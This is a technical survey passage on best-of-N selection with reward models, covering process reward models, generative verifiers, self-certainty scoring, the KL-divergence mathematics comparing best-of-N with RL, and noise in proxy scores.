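A process reward model (PRM) learns from labels on individual steps, whereas the label "wrong" on a twenty-line solution doesn't show an ORM which line was at fault. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to label steps in solutions that a model based on GPT-4 had written for problems from MATH. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. A step is positive if it is correct and makes progress, neutral if it is correct but makes none, and negative otherwise. For most of the data, labelers stopped at the first negative step.

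A PRM takes no more compute to run than an ORM of the same size, because it produces all its step scores in one pass over the solution. The expense is in labeling the steps. To make each label more useful, Lightman and colleagues mostly chose solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their current PRM, since the PRM must have scored at least one step wrongly. In a simulation with smaller models, they estimated that labels on solutions chosen in a similar way were 2.6 times as useful as labels on a random sample.

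They then compared scorers on 500 MATH problems held out of training, with up to 1,860 solutions to each. Choosing the solution with the highest PRM score out of all 1,860 solved 78.2% of the problems. The ORM did only slightly better than a majority vote, which returns the most common final answer. The PRM's lead over both grew with the number of candidates. The PRM also did best on recent exams that the models could not have seen in training. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with 100 candidates each.

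| Exam | Problems | ORM | PRM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9 | 86.7 | 80.0 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9 | 80.0 | 71.7 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8 | 86.7 | 82.2 |
| AMC 10 and 12 (math competitions) | 84 | 49.1 | 53.2 | 32.8 |
| All | 234 | 63.8 | 72.9 | 61.3 |

The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams, and its small overall lead comes entirely from the competition problems. The most common answer to those problems was usually wrong, so even a mediocre scorer could improve on it.

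This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step labels, because the ORM and the PRM were trained on different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled version with smaller models, using their large PRM in place of human labelers. They trained scorers on the same solutions with three kinds of labels: the large PRM's label for each step, its single label for the whole solution, and a check of the final answer. With 500 candidates, step labels gave the best results at every training set size, and the PRM's whole-solution labels beat the final-answer check. So an ORM's weakness comes partly from training on solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning and are marked correct, but labeling where a solution goes wrong helps even when such solutions are not marked correct.

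Uesato and colleagues found in 2022 that step labels and outcome labels led to similar accuracy on grade-school problems. Lightman and colleagues found an advantage for step labels, and they attribute the different result to the amount of data. In their experiments, a small set of step labels did about as well as a large set of outcome labels, and step labels pulled ahead as both sets grew.

To rank whole solutions, a PRM's step scores have to become one number. If $p_t$ is the estimated probability that step $t$ is correct, the usual choices are

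$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t, \qquad \min_t\, p_t, \qquad p_T,$$

that is, the product, the minimum and the last step's score. Suppose solution A has ten steps with 0.95 each, and solution B has three steps with 0.99, 0.70 and 0.99. The product prefers B, by 0.69 to 0.60. The minimum prefers A, by 0.95 to 0.70. The last score prefers B, despite its doubtful middle step. The product penalizes long solutions even if every step looks sound. The last score makes sense only if the PRM's training makes it an estimate for the whole solution, as an ORM's score is.

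Lightman and colleagues found little difference between using the product and using the minimum. Accuracy was 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum, a difference of three problems out of 500. When neutral steps counted as negative, the figures were 77.4% and 77.8%, respectively.

In one of their examples, a trigonometry problem, the generator succeeded in only 0.1% of attempts, or about two of the 1,860, and the PRM ranked a correct solution first. In another, the PRM missed a counting error. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the problem asks for the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The solution counted only one way for Bob to return a ball of the color he received, but he has two balls of that color, so its answer of 1/6 should have been 1/3.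 Each line looks reasonable by itself, and a reader has to work the problem out to notice the error.

### Verifiers that write before they score

A language model can work such a problem out if it writes an assessment before giving a verdict. Models that do this are called generative verifiers. The version that needs the fewest resources is "LLM-as-a-judge", an ordinary model prompted to check a solution.

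Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, tested this approach with reasoning models on ProcessBench, a set of math solutions with the first wrong step marked. They measured F1, which is high only if a model both finds the first wrong step and accepts correct solutions. Changing a few words of the instructions could move F1 by 3 to 4 points. Some models solved the problem themselves instead of checking the given solution, and others repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens without reaching a verdict.

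A little training fixed most of these faults. Khalifa and colleagues had the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview write assessments of solutions from PRM800K. They kept 1,000 assessments that were reasonably short and agreed with the human label on every step, and fine-tuned several models on them. Training the largest took 4.5 hours on one graphics processor. The resulting models, called ThinkPRM, learned from about 8,000 step labels. For comparison, they trained a conventional PRM, which outputs scores directly, from the same base model on 712,000 labels.

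ThinkPRM beat the conventional PRM by up to 8 F1 points on ProcessBench. When the two scored candidates for MATH problems, ThinkPRM did better or about equally well at every pool size. It also led by 8 percentage points on 86 physics questions and 4.5 points on 200 programming problems, or about seven and nine more correct answers, although neither PRM was trained outside math. Most of the best-of-N experiments added up the scores of candidates with the same final answer, so they don't show how well ThinkPRM picks a single candidate.

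Step labels mattered even for choosing which assessments to train on. Khalifa and colleagues also tried ignoring the step labels and instead keeping every assessment whose overall verdict matched the correctness of the final answer. This gave them 128,000 assessments instead of 65,000, but the resulting verifier was clearly worse.

The main drawback is the extra computation. ThinkPRM's assessments typically run from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, so checking 32 candidates means generating 32,000 to 160,000 tokens, while a conventional PRM only reads the solutions. Those tokens could be used to generate more candidates instead, which would be better if the pool contains no correct answer. Averaging four independent assessments of each partial solution takes still more computation, but it raised accuracy in a beam search on MATH by more than 5 points.

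Generative verifiers also tend to give extreme scores. ThinkPRM takes its score from the probability of a word such as "yes" or "no", which is usually close to 0 or 1, so many candidates can be almost tied. *RewardBench 2* describes a similar problem with general-purpose models, which often give several of four candidate answers the same rating from 1 to 10. Marking one step wrong also makes ThinkPRM more likely to mark later steps wrong.

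A small specialized scorer can outperform a large general-purpose judge. On *RewardBench 2*, the leading reward model, which has only 8 billion parameters, averaged 84.1% over all six subjects, compared with 79.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its biggest lead was in distinguishing answers to the question from answers to a slightly different one. Gemini did better on math, where it picked the correct answer to 89.8% of the questions, compared with 77.6% for the reward model.

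### Step labels without people

Human step labels are expensive. One substitute is to construct solutions whose first mistake is known in advance, as Chi and Wang (2026) do in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*. They build a chain of deductions that a symbolic prover confirms, replace one step with a conclusion that doesn't follow, and recompute the later steps as if that conclusion were true. Then they translate both chains into ordinary language. The corrupted chain resembles a real wrong solution, in which one mistake leads to many steps that are consistent with it.

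Using the resulting PRMs instead of the untrained base models to choose among eight candidates raised the average score on seven logic benchmarks from 0.528 to 0.591 with Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.567 to 0.615 with Qwen 2.5 7B. Other PRMs for the same two models reached up to 0.575 and 0.610, so most of the gain was available without the new data.

Chi and Wang also gave 100 of their solutions, each 7 to 10 steps long, to much larger models. Gemini 3.1 labeled 94.1% of steps correctly but found the first mistake in only 82.5% of the solutions. GPT-5 scored 86.6% and 57.5%. Finding the exact step matters less for best-of-N, where a wrong solution only has to get a low score, than for methods that rewrite from the mistake.

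Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, take labels from a by-product of the model's own computation. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts, according to probabilities that it computes. For each step $i$, they define a confidence score

$$C_i = \tilde M_i + \tilde H_i - \tilde D_i,$$

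where $M_i$ is the average probability that goes to the chosen experts, $H_i$ is the same average over the start of the step, and $D_i$ is its variation within the step. The tildes mean that each quantity is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over the steps of that solution. Deng and colleagues labeled solutions in this way with a 30-billion-parameter model and trained an ordinary 7-billion-parameter PRM to predict the labels. Averaged over six benchmarks, it beat the best rival PRM with automatic labels by 1.4 to 1.7 points, depending on the model that wrote the solutions.

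Those results don't carry over directly to best-of-N. The PRM had to find the weakest step in a single solution, and the generator then rewrote the solution from there. Because the labels were rescaled within each solution, they show only how a step compares with others in the same solution. A step with a high label in a hopeless solution may be worse than one with a low label in a good solution, so ranking whole candidates would probably require labels on a common scale.

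### Signals from the generator itself

The generator's own token probabilities can score an answer without a second model. The most obvious score is the log-probability of the whole answer, but each additional token lowers it, so it favors short answers. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a 100-token answer scores −22 and a 200-token answer scores −45. Dividing by the number of tokens removes this bias and gives the average log-probability. Ranking answers by this average is equivalent to ranking them by perplexity, a common measure of how poorly a model predicts a text.

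Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, propose a score that uses the probabilities of all the tokens the model could have written:

$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\big(V\,p(j\mid x,y_{<i})\big),$$

where $n$ is the length of the answer, $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $p(j \mid x, y_{<i})$ is the probability of token $j$ at position $i$. This is the average KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, from a uniform distribution to the model's. It is 0 if the model finds all tokens equally likely and grows as the model rules more of them out.

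If the vocabulary has four tokens, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 at a given position, the self-certainty there is 0.43. If the probabilities are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, it is 2.08. Self-certainty at a position does not depend on which token the model draws there, but log-probability does. In the first case, the log-probability is −0.36 for the likely token and −2.30 for any of the others.

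Kang and colleagues compared the two scores with trained scorers and majority voting, using answers from Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and CRUXEval-O, where the task is to predict a short program's output.

| Way of choosing | GSM8K, N = 8 | GSM8K, N = 64 | CRUXEval-O, N = 8 | CRUXEval-O, N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 82.1 | 82.1 | 42.9 | 42.9 |
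| Perplexity | 87.0 | 87.8 | 44.7 | 45.1 |
| Self-certainty | 87.3 | 88.9 | 45.4 | 45.8 |
| ORM | 88.6 | 89.9 | 42.0 | 39.6 |
| PRM | 93.5 | 95.2 | 47.5 | 48.6 |
| Majority vote | 89.4 | 91.0 | 47.6 | 50.4 |

Self-certainty beat perplexity in every column, though sometimes by less than a point. The difference was larger on MATH, where increasing the number of candidates from 8 to 64 raised accuracy from 54.6% to 56.7% with self-certainty but lowered it from 53.3% to 52.0% with perplexity. Kang and colleagues found that perplexity tends to favor responses that never reach an answer.

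Self-certainty was also safer than the ORM on the programming task. The ORM did worse there than taking the first answer, and worse still with a larger pool, probably because it had learned to judge a different kind of problem. But majority voting beat self-certainty in all four columns and takes as little compute, so self-certainty is mainly useful for tasks where voting is impossible because no two answers match, such as writing code. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, choosing by self-certainty beat taking the model's single most likely answer with both generators that Kang and colleagues tested.

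The method also needs the full probability distribution at every position, which many commercial services don't provide. And when a model is confidently wrong, the method gives a wrong answer a high score. This risk is likely to be greatest on the hardest problems, where the generator's usual approach fails and the correct solution is unusual.

Length is the crudest signal, and it can influence scores not designed to measure it. A summed log-probability favors short answers, a product of step scores favors solutions with few steps, and Stiennon and colleagues' reward model overrated long summaries. An easy check for this bias is to compare the average length of the selected answers with that of the whole pool.

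### Filtering before ranking

A quick check and a learned scorer often work better together than separately. Suppose a pool has one correct candidate and 99 wrong ones, and the scorer has a 95% chance of ranking the correct one above each wrong one. If those comparisons were independent, the correct candidate would come first only 0.6% of the time. If tests first remove 90 of the wrong candidates, the figure rises to 63%. Real errors aren't independent, so the actual difference is smaller, but the scorer still has fewer chances to rank a wrong candidate above the correct one when fewer wrong candidates remain.

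AlphaCode, a system that DeepMind built in 2022 for programming competitions, filters a very large pool of candidate programs by running them on the few example inputs and outputs that come with each problem. This eliminates most candidates, but many wrong programs survive because there are so few examples. AlphaCode then runs the survivors on additional inputs and groups together programs that produce the same outputs, which doesn't require knowing the correct outputs. It submits one program from each group to avoid wasting its limited submissions on programs that differ only in their text.

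In 2025, Anthropic described a SWE-bench pipeline that combines tests with a learned scorer. The model makes several parallel attempts to fix a software issue, the system discards every attempt that breaks the project's existing regression tests, and a scoring model ranks the rest. These tests check that old features still work, and a patch that changes nothing would pass them all, so the scoring model has to judge whether a patch fixes the issue.

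Filtering first also saves money when the filter is cheaper to run than the scorer, as it usually is when the scorer is a generative verifier. But if a strict filter uses a faulty test, it can reject the only correct candidate, and the ranking can't bring it back. In the example above, a filter that wrongly removes the correct candidate 10% of the time lowers the success rate from 63% to 57%, which is still far better than no filter.

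### Whether benchmark scores predict the result

Developers would like to choose a reward model by its published benchmark score instead of running a best-of-N experiment with each one. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly is optimal for best-of-N, whatever the generator and the number of candidates. In reinforcement learning, a perfectly accurate reward model can give worse results than a less accurate one, because training also depends on how far apart the scores are, while best-of-N uses only their order. The theorem doesn't cover imperfect reward models, so it doesn't show whether one with 80% accuracy on a benchmark is better for best-of-N than one with 75%.

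The correlation of 0.87 between *RewardBench 2* scores and best-of-16 results, mentioned in the first section, comes from 113 reward models and seven tasks. Scores on the benchmark's math questions predicted results in math and coding especially well, while scores on its factuality questions correlated most strongly with results overall. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports the same pattern on a smaller scale, with higher-scoring reward models bringing larger gains from best-of-N in code and math.

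A correlation of 0.87 means that benchmark scores account for about three quarters of the variation in results. The correlation also covers reward models of widely varying quality, and it is easier to tell a poor one from a good one than to choose between the two best. The benchmark may also predict results less well with a stronger generator than the small one in that test, or with hundreds of candidates instead of 16, because rare scorer errors matter more when there are more candidates.

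Benchmark scores were less closely linked to performance after reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* trained models with 17 of the reward models, and those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similar results. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the model being trained were built on different post-trained versions of Llama 3.1. A high benchmark score is therefore a better reason to use a reward model for selection than for training.

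The evidence is much less encouraging for personal preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can judge what a particular user would like, and compares their ranking on the benchmark with their ranking in best-of-N. The rank correlation was 0.26, and it was 0.09 for two older benchmarks adapted for this purpose. These values are consistent with ranking just six reward models. With so few models, even a correlation of 0.5 could easily arise by chance, so the results neither establish a link nor rule out a strong one.

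A benchmark score can also mislead if the pool mixes answers from several generators. *RewardBench 2* reports, from a test with 977 prompts and answers from eight models, that reward models slightly favor text from the language model they were built on. In a mixed pool, this preference gives one generator's answers an advantage unrelated to their quality. It mostly cancels out if all candidates come from one generator, because it raises every score.

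## What taking the maximum does to the distribution of answers

Best-of-N does not change the model's parameters, but the answers users receive no longer follow the reference policy's distribution. High-scoring answers become more common and low-scoring ones rarer. A short calculation gives the exact change in each answer's probability, which lets us compare best-of-N with reinforcement learning.

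### The probability of each answer

For a given prompt, suppose no two different answers have the same score. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a single draw from the reference policy scores no higher than the answer $y$, and let $F^-(y)$ be the probability that it scores strictly lower. Then $F(y) - F^-(y)$ is $\pi(y)$, the probability of drawing $y$ itself.

All N draws score no higher than $y$ with probability $F(y)^N$. In some of those pools every draw scores strictly lower, so $y$ is absent. This happens with probability $F^-(y)^N$. In the remaining pools $y$ is present and nothing beats it, so best-of-N returns it with probability

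$$\pi_N(y) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N.$$

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* by placing the answers along a line from 0 to 1 in rising order of score, with each answer taking up a length equal to its probability. A draw is then a random point on the line, and best-of-N keeps the rightmost of N points.

Suppose that a model has only three possible answers, and N = 4.

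| Answer | Reference probability | $F^-$ | $F$ | Best-of-4 probability | Ratio to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3471 | 1.16 |
| Best | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5904 | 2.95 |

At N = 4, the best answer becomes almost three times as likely. The middle answer also becomes slightly more likely, because it is often selected when the best one isn't sampled, but at N = 16 its probability falls to 2.8%.

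Best-of-N can multiply an answer's probability by at most N, since it can return an answer only if at least one of the N draws produced it. An answer that the model writes once in a million draws will appear at most 64 times in a million with best-of-64. The same limit applies to flaws. If 0.1% of the model's answers have a flaw, at most 6.4% of best-of-64's answers will have it, and the share gets that high only if the scorer strongly favors the flaw.

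When answers are long, each one has a tiny probability, and the ratio is close to $N F(y)^{N-1}$. At N = 64, the ratio is above 1 only for the top 6% of answers, and the rest become less likely than before. The ratio depends only on an answer's rank, so doubling every score or widening the gaps between the highest ones does not change it.

### How far the winner moves from the reference policy

The usual measure of the overall change is the KL divergence. For a new distribution $q$, it is

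$$D(q\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi(y)},$$

which is 0 if the two distributions are the same. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Researchers prefer a small KL divergence because it suggests that selection or training has left the model's other abilities largely intact.

If every answer has a tiny probability, the KL divergence of best-of-N is easy to calculate. Let $u = F(y)$ be the winner's position on the line from 0 to 1. The logarithm of the ratio is then $\log N + (N-1)\log u$. Since $u$ is the largest of N random numbers between 0 and 1, the average of $\log u$ is $-1/N$, and the divergence is

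$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

This gives 1.84 nats at N = 16, 3.17 at N = 64 and 5.91 at N = 1,000. Each doubling of N adds slightly less than $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats.

Many papers, including Stiennon and colleagues' work on summarization, used this formula as if it were exact. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-N returns the worse one with probability $1/2^N$, so for large N it almost always returns the better one, and the divergence approaches $\log 2$ without exceeding it. The formula gives 1.84 nats at N = 16 and keeps growing as N increases.

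In the three-answer example, the true divergence at N = 4 is 0.56 nats, and the formula gives 0.64. The true value can't exceed $\log(1/0.2)$, or 1.61 nats, for any N, because once best-of-N returns the best answer every time, more draws have no effect.

The formula is accurate when the pool is unlikely to contain the same answer twice. If no answer has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2N(N-1)\delta$, so the formula is close when $N^2\delta$ is much smaller than 1. If $\delta$ is one in a million, the error at N = 16 is below 0.0005 nats. At N = 1,000 the bound is about 2 nats, which is too loose to be of much use, although the actual error may be much smaller.

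Most essays and long solutions meet this condition, but short factual answers often don't. Beirami and colleagues tested a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", which it answers in much the same way every time. The formula's value was far too high even at about 20 draws. They propose an estimate that also uses the reference policy's probability for the selected answer. This estimate is never higher than the formula's value, and it stayed close to the true value in their numerical examples. They conjecture that the estimate's average never falls below the true value, and the conjecture held in tens of thousands of random trials.

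Many published plots of reward against KL divergence use the formula to calculate the divergence for best-of-N. Because of the error, they overstate how far the method moved from the reference policy. The real trade-off between reward and divergence is at least as good as the plots show.

### Win rate and diminishing returns

To find the win rate of best-of-N against a single answer from the reference policy, imagine drawing N + 1 answers and setting one aside at random as the opponent. Each of the N + 1 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the opponent wins once in N + 1 times and best-of-N wins the rest:

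$$\text{win rate} \le \frac{N}{N+1}.$$

This is an upper bound because the two sides sometimes produce the same answer, and a tie counts as half a win. In the three-answer example, the win rate at N = 4 is 77% and the bound is 80%. With two equally likely answers, the win rate never exceeds 75%, since the opponent also gives the better answer half the time.

The table shows how the returns diminish. The last column gives the winner's average score in standard deviations above the reference policy's mean, assuming that scores are normally distributed.

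| N | KL formula (nats) | Highest win rate | Average score of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 1.03 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 88.9% | 1.42 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 1.77 |
| 32 | 2.50 | 97.0% | 2.07 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% | 2.34 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% | 3.24 |

If scores are normally distributed, going from one answer to two raises the expected best score by 0.56 standard deviations, and going from 32 to 64 raises it by 0.27. For any distribution, each extra answer adds less on average than the one before. Whether each doubling also adds less depends on the upper tail. It does for a normal distribution, but if the upper tail falls off exponentially, each later doubling adds about the same amount.

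These win rates also take the score itself as the judge, so a person comparing the same answers will prefer the winner less often.

### The policy that reinforcement learning aims for

Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback maximizes the average reward minus a KL penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[r(y)] - \beta\, D(q\,\|\,\pi).$$

The weight $\beta$ sets how much reward one nat of divergence has to bring to be worthwhile. The best possible policy under this objective is

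$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Researchers call it the exponentially tilted policy. The proof takes one line of algebra: for any $q$, the objective equals $\beta\log Z - \beta D(q\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$, and the second term disappears only when $q = \pi_\beta$. It follows that no policy with the same KL divergence can have a higher average reward. Real training only approximates this policy.

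Tilting and best-of-N both multiply each reference probability by a factor that rises with the score. The factor depends on the size of the score for tilting and on its rank for best-of-N. Suppose the three answers in the earlier example have scores of 0, 1 and 2. The reference policy has an average score of 0.70, and best-of-4 raises it to 1.53 with a divergence of 0.56 nats. The tilted policy with the same divergence has a $\beta$ of about 0.72. It gives the answers probabilities of 10%, 25% and 65% and has an average score of 1.55, so best-of-4 gets nearly all of the reward available at that divergence.

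Changing the best answer's score from 2 to 10 does not change best-of-4's probabilities. The tilted policy with the same divergence now moves probability from the middle answer to the best one and has an average score of 7.0, compared with 6.3 for best-of-4.

### How close best-of-N comes to the best trade-off

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) shows that the policy with the highest win rate against the reference policy at a given KL divergence is a tilted policy that uses the score's percentile, $F(y)$, in place of the score. At the same KL divergence, best-of-N's win rate is never more than one percentage point lower. The gap is largest at N = 2, where best-of-N wins 66.7% of comparisons and the optimal policy wins 67.6%.

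The proof assumes that scores are continuous, so ties never happen, and that selection uses the true ranking of the answers. The shape of the score distribution doesn't matter, because percentiles are spread evenly for any continuous distribution. In a three-answer example where ties are common, Beirami and colleagues still found the two trade-off curves very close, even though the two methods gave the answers quite different probabilities.

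Win rate is a natural measure when the only data are people's choices between pairs of answers, which don't show how much better one answer is than the other. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that it is the wrong measure if rewards have a meaningful scale, since it counts narrow and large wins equally.

For average reward, the result depends on how the scores are distributed. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* bounds the gain that any policy can make at a given KL divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) uses the upper tail of the scores for this. If they are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the most that any policy can gain is

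$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,D(q\,\|\,\pi)},$$

and the tilted policy gains exactly that. At the divergence of best-of-16, the limit is 1.92 standard deviations, and best-of-16 gains 1.77. At N = 1,000, the figures are 3.44 and 3.24. Best-of-N therefore gets between 90% and 95% of the possible gain from N = 2 to N = 1,000.

When a score has only two values, such as right and wrong, best-of-N lies exactly on the optimal curve if it breaks ties at random. It makes correct answers more likely as a group and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, as tilting does. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, found the corresponding condition for continuous scores. The two policies are identical only if

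$$F(y) = e^{(r(y)-b)/(\beta(N-1))}$$

for all scores up to a maximum $b$. This makes best-of-N's factor, $N F(y)^{N-1}$, proportional to $e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Scores with this distribution crowd toward the maximum and thin out below it, unlike a bell curve, in which the highest scores are the rarest.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three answers, which have probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Until N is about 50, best-of-N has a much lower average reward than the best possible at the same divergence. At N = 4, its average reward is 0.239, while the tilted policy with the same divergence reaches 0.318. Best-of-4 raises the middle answer's probability from 20% to 50%, which adds a lot of divergence but little reward. Tilting shifts more probability to the rare answer, whose reward is five times as high.

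Other proofs show that the two policies become more alike as answers get longer. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a model draws each token independently and that an answer's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards. It lets N grow as $e^{m\delta}$, where $m$ is the number of tokens and $\delta$ is the allowed divergence per token. As $m$ grows, both policies produce answers with nearly the same mix of tokens, and the KL divergence between the policies, divided by $m$, goes to zero.

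Real language models choose each token based on the earlier ones. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the proof to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of preceding tokens, with a reward that adds up over neighboring parts of the text. This removes the least realistic assumption about the model, but the assumption about the reward remains doubtful. For example, the value of a mathematical solution isn't a sum over its parts, since one wrong step can ruin it.

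The required N is also large. At 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token answer needs $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, draws. Because the proofs concern the difference per token, the total difference over a long answer could still be large. Small numerical tests provide more practical support. Yang and colleagues generated random reference distributions and rewards over more than 1,000 possible answers and found that the divergence between best-of-N and the tilted policy was at most 0.01 nats for every N up to 1,000. With fewer than ten possible answers, it stayed below 0.5 nats.

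A simpler rule than best-of-N is to keep drawing answers until one passes a fixed score. If a quarter of the answers pass, this takes four draws on average, wins 87.5% of comparisons and has a divergence of 1.39 nats. Best-of-4 also takes four draws but wins only 80%. Best-of-8 wins 88.9% with a lower divergence, 1.20 nats, but takes twice as many draws. Beirami and colleagues conclude that best-of-N is better when staying close to the reference policy matters, and a threshold is better when compute is the main constraint.

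KL divergence is an imperfect measure of how much a model has changed. Gui and colleagues compared best-of-8 with DPO and IPO, two methods that train directly on preference pairs, using a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Best-of-8 had a high win rate and hardly changed the length of the answers. DPO and IPO reached comparable win rates only with settings that nearly doubled the average length in some cases, and the estimated KL divergence didn't reflect this increase well.

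All these optimality results treat the score used for selection as the true reward. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) stress in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that best-of-N's effectiveness depends critically on the quality of this proxy. The choice between average reward and win rate as the measure of performance also matters more when the score is imperfect. Sriraman and Block explain that the examples in which best-of-N is suboptimal for average reward rely on rare answers with extreme true rewards. Misjudging those answers can greatly change the average, but it barely affects the win rate because each comparison counts the same.

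### Selection and reinforcement learning in practice

Nakano and colleagues made an early comparison of reinforcement learning and best-of-N with the same reward model in their work on WebGPT, a question-answering system from 2021. They first trained GPT-3 models to imitate people using a web browser, then applied one of the two methods to the imitation models. For best-of-N, they chose N according to model size to use compute efficiently: 4 samples for 760 million parameters, 16 for 13 billion and 64 for 175 billion.

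| Answers from the 175-billion-parameter model | Compared with | How often people preferred them |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | Imitation model, one answer | 58% |
| Best-of-64 | Imitation model, one answer | 68% |
| Best-of-64 | Answers by the people it imitated | 56% |
| Best-of-64 | Top-voted Reddit answers | 69% |

If the reward model that selected the answers had also been the judge, best-of-64 would have beaten the imitation model about 98% of the time instead of 68%.

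Nakano and colleagues give several possible reasons for best-of-N's advantage. It used far more compute per question, and 64 attempts let the model visit many more websites and evaluate afterward which ones had been useful. Best-of-N may also have been less able to exploit the reward model, which had learned mostly from answers by the imitation model and best-of-N. Best-of-N also doesn't need the careful tuning that reinforcement learning does. The starting point mattered too, because better tuning of the imitation model closed much of the gap they first saw between it and reinforcement learning.

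Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-N brought little benefit over best-of-N alone. Both methods optimize against the same reward model, and reinforcement learning had made the model's answers less varied, so selecting among them helped less.

The comparison favors best-of-N partly because it doesn't hold compute equal. Reinforcement learning did help when the budget allowed only a few samples. It can also move further from the reference policy, because best-of-N's divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. Best-of-N needs about 60,000 draws per prompt to reach a divergence of 10 nats, and over a billion to reach 20. A model trained with reinforcement learning can diverge that far and still answer with a single draw.

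Later experiments show that the result depends heavily on the task. In mathematics, Yue and colleagues found that a model without reinforcement learning caught up with the trained one at a few hundred samples. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) made the same comparison for programs that draw pictures. Reinforcement learning raised the best score at every N tested, and the fitted curves met only when extended to between 1 million and 100 million samples. Those figures are uncertain because they lie far beyond the data, but the contrast with mathematics is large.

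The tilted policy and best-of-N can produce much more similar results than two actual training runs do. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) approximated the tilted policy by reweighting 8,192 sampled answers per prompt. The tilted policy's gains followed the same curve as best-of-N's as the number of comparisons used to train the reward model increased.

Nakano and colleagues suggested changing the training objective so that reinforcement learning would improve the results of best-of-N instead of competing with it. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) does this for tasks with checkable answers with max@k training, which rewards the best answer in a group. The method worked well only with rewards that can take intermediate values, such as the share of tests a program passes.

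## How selection against an imperfect score goes wrong

A reward model's score is only an estimate of quality. The highest-scoring answer may be very good, or its score may be too high, and a larger pool makes both more likely. Economists call the second effect the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. The harm from overestimates depends on which answers get them.

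### Random noise wastes selection

Suppose that an answer's proxy score is $X + Z$, where $X$ is its true quality and $Z$ is noise. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and independent of each other. The winner's average score is then $m_N\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$, where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. On average, true quality accounts for a fraction $\mathrm{Var}(X)/(\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z))$ of any score, and noise accounts for the rest. Multiplying the two gives the winner's expected true quality:

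$$\mathbb{E}[X_{\text{winner}}] = m_N\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}}.$$

The table gives the result for 100 candidates whose true quality has a standard deviation of 1.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 3 | 7.93 | 0.79 |

The noisiest scorer produces the highest winning score but selects the worst answer. Drawing more candidates improves the answer only slowly. With noise of standard deviation 3, even 10,000 candidates bring the winner's true quality only to 1.22, slightly less than 16 candidates achieve with noise of standard deviation 1. Noise of this kind makes selection less effective, but the winner's true quality still rises with $N$ because $m_N$ keeps growing. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*,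 prove that nearly the same split between quality and noise holds for other noise distributions, as long as the noise stays within narrow limits and true quality is normally distributed.

Independent noise in the score can't make best-of-N worse on average than a single draw, whatever the noise's distribution. If good and bad answers are equally likely to get each error, a better answer is always at least as likely to be selected as a worse one.

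### A rare exploit reverses it

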